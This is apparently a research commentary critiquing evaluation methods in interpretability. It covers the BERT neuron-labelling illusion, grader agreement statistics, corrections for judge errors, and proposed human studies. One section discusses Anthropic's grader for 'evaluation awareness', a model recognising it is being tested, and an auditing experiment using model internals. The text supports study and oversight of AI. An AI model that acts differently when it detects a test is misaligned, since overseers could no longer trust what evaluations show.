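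People can agree with one another and still be wrong about a model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model by reading the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who read only one of these collections would have a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

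Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in the model's activation space, and others contained random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

| Sentences in the set | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
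|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere. When they did find a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences, it covered 6.8 of them on average. The sentences did have something in common, but that doesn't show that the neuron represents it. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text, and random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did.

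Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. Within each collection, the sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but those sentences differ between collections. Some directions have a more general meaning. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

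The annotators agreed on 92% of the neurons and 62% of the random sets, so they agreed most where the evidence was most likely to mislead them. High agreement between human raters is good evidence that they see the same thing in the text, but it doesn't show that their theory about the model is right.

An auditor who reads many NLA explanations from one transcript could make the same mistake. Anthropic's researchers recommend looking for themes that recur, but a theme may recur because of the transcript's subject or the verbalizer's habits. Someone could adapt the annotators' random sets as a control by mixing in explanations from unrelated transcripts, hiding the source of each, and checking whether the auditor finds the theme only where it should be. Testing the theme on other transcripts would also help, as when the researchers looked at switches into five languages instead of only the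 Russian example.

### The hand checks behind the NLA results

In the most specific human check in Anthropic's paper, two of the researchers graded 186 explanations for evaluation awareness by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the grader hard to design because it has to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. It counts "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness because the phrase names a benchmark, but doesn't count "Indian chemistry exam format".

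Agreement of 97% on 186 explanations means five or six disagreements, but the researchers don't report how many of the explanations indicated awareness. The table shows three hypothetical samples, each with six disagreements.

| Explanations that indicate awareness | Of these, flagged by the grader | Other explanations flagged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 90 | 3 | 97% |
| 18 | 15 | 3 | 97% |
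| 6 | 0 | 0 | 97% |

The grader's agreement with human judgement is the same on all three samples, but its performance differs. It is excellent with the first. With the second, it misses a sixth of the positive cases, and a sixth of its flags are wrong. With the third, it is useless because it never flags anything. To show these differences, researchers need to report separately how many positive cases the grader finds and how many negative cases it wrongly flags.

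Wrong flags matter most because a single one makes a transcript count as aware. Even if the grader had wrongly flagged none of 180 negative explanations, its true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. At that rate, more than half of all transcripts would count as aware by mistake.

The results on real traffic are more reassuring than the hand check. Fewer than 1% of ordinary claude.ai transcripts counted as aware, so false positives must be very rare there. They could still be more common on benchmarks, where explanations often describe exam-like formats and are hardest to grade. The hand check also shows only that the grader's judgements of the explanations match the researchers' own.

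For the auditing experiment, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, matched their judgements. They then froze the rubric and applied it to every run. This is a sensible way to write a rubric, but agreement on those 22 reports can't show how accurate the grader is, because the rubric was adjusted to produce it. Even perfect agreement on 22 new reports would not rule out an error rate of up to about 13%, which is as large as the success rate of some NLA-equipped agents.

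The researchers added a clause to the rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, because an earlier version had given too little credit to reports that relied on internals instead of training data. If the grader applied the clause too generously, agents with an NLA would benefit most. However, agents with SAEs could also cite internals, and they rarely succeeded, so general leniency is unlikely to explain the NLA's advantage.

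The claim-checking results have less human validation. The researchers describe their claim judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, as "generally reliable" but give no error rate. Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgements as a limitation. They use some mechanical safeguards. For example, they reject a reported writing defect unless the quoted words appear exactly in the explanation, and they ask each hard-negative question with the two answers in both orders, in case the judge favours a position. These safeguards catch invented quotations and position bias, but not cases where the judge quotes a passage correctly and misreads it.

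### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its results. Let $r$ be the true share of false claims, $c$ the share of false claims that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The measured share of false claims is then

$$m = c\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$r = \frac{m-f}{c-f}$$

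Suppose a judge catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 30% of claims are false, the judge correctly flags 27% of all claims and wrongly flags another 7%, for a measured rate of 34%. The formula recovers the true rate, since $(0.34 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.30$.

A constant error rate does little harm when researchers compare checkpoints, because it shrinks real changes but doesn't reverse them. An error rate that changes during training is more serious, and it is plausible here because the writing gets worse. A judge may reject a true claim because it appears in a broken sentence or next to a contradictory one. The table shows how changes in the judge's accuracy can affect a measured trend.

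| True rate of false claims | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| 43% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 80% | 100% | 10% | 82% |

In the first two rows, the measured rate of false claims rises even though only the judge has changed. Using the early error rates to correct the later result would move it further from the true rate, from 55% to 56%. The third row shows that if wrong flags doubled while the true rate fell from 50% to 43%, the measured rate would stay flat. The Claude NLAs could therefore in principle have improved even though their measured rate was roughly flat.

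The last two rows are closer to the small open models, where most claims are false. Because so few claims are true, the measured rate would rise by only two points if the judge wrongly flagged 20% of true claims instead of 10%. But if the false claims became more obviously wrong and the judge caught all of them instead of 90%, the rate would rise by eight points. Lek and colleagues measured increases of up to 11 points. A change in the judge's accuracy could therefore account for much of the rise, although nothing suggests that a change this large happened.

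To rule it out, researchers would have to check a large sample of claims by hand at each checkpoint. If they labelled 100 true and 100 false claims at each of two checkpoints, and the measured rate was near 50%, the corrected change would still be uncertain by about plus or minus seven percentage points, before counting sampling error in the measured rate. The correction also assumes that the human labels are all correct, although some will be wrong.

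### Why human approval is not ground truth

Asking people which explanations are best doesn't avoid these problems, because a reader who sees only the explanation can't tell a true detail from an invented one and has to go by how convincing it sounds. In psychology experiments, people have rated bad explanations of behaviour more highly when irrelevant neuroscience was added. Names, quotations and technical terms could have a similar effect in an NLA explanation, although details are the least reliable kind of claim NLAs make.

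The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write in a confident, detailed style. Its prompt tells Claude to be specific and precise, and invites it to include examples from the text. Claude can do this accurately because it has the passage. The verbalizer keeps this style throughout training but has only the activation, so its explanations can seem careful whether or not the activation contains the details they give.

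Preference ratings could also be misleading about whether explanations grow more informative over training. Later explanations contain more repetition and contradiction, so people might prefer the earlier ones even if the later ones would help them answer more questions. People might also prefer the later ones for their extra detail, even if that detail is false.

The four studies that followed explanations through training all used language models as readers and judges. None includes a human study that relates FVE to how useful people find the explanations or how well people answer questions using them. Karvonen and colleagues also used language models as the predictors when they tested whether explanations help to predict behaviour. A language model may handle repetitive text better than a person, or may pick up patterns in the wording that a person would miss, so these results don't measure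 how informative the explanations are to people.

Oikarinen and colleagues mention a large study of image models that tested people directly. Participants saw examples of high and low activation for a neuron, without text descriptions, and then predicted whether a new image would activate it strongly. A version for NLAs could give each participant an explanation from a randomly chosen checkpoint and a question with a known answer, then record their answer and how helpful they found the explanation. Researchers could then compare accuracy and ratings with FVE, and check whether the explanations people rate highly are the ones that help them answer correctly.

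Such a study would need about 900 independent answers per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85%, and about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting a gain as small as the Opus 4.6 NLA's on Classification.
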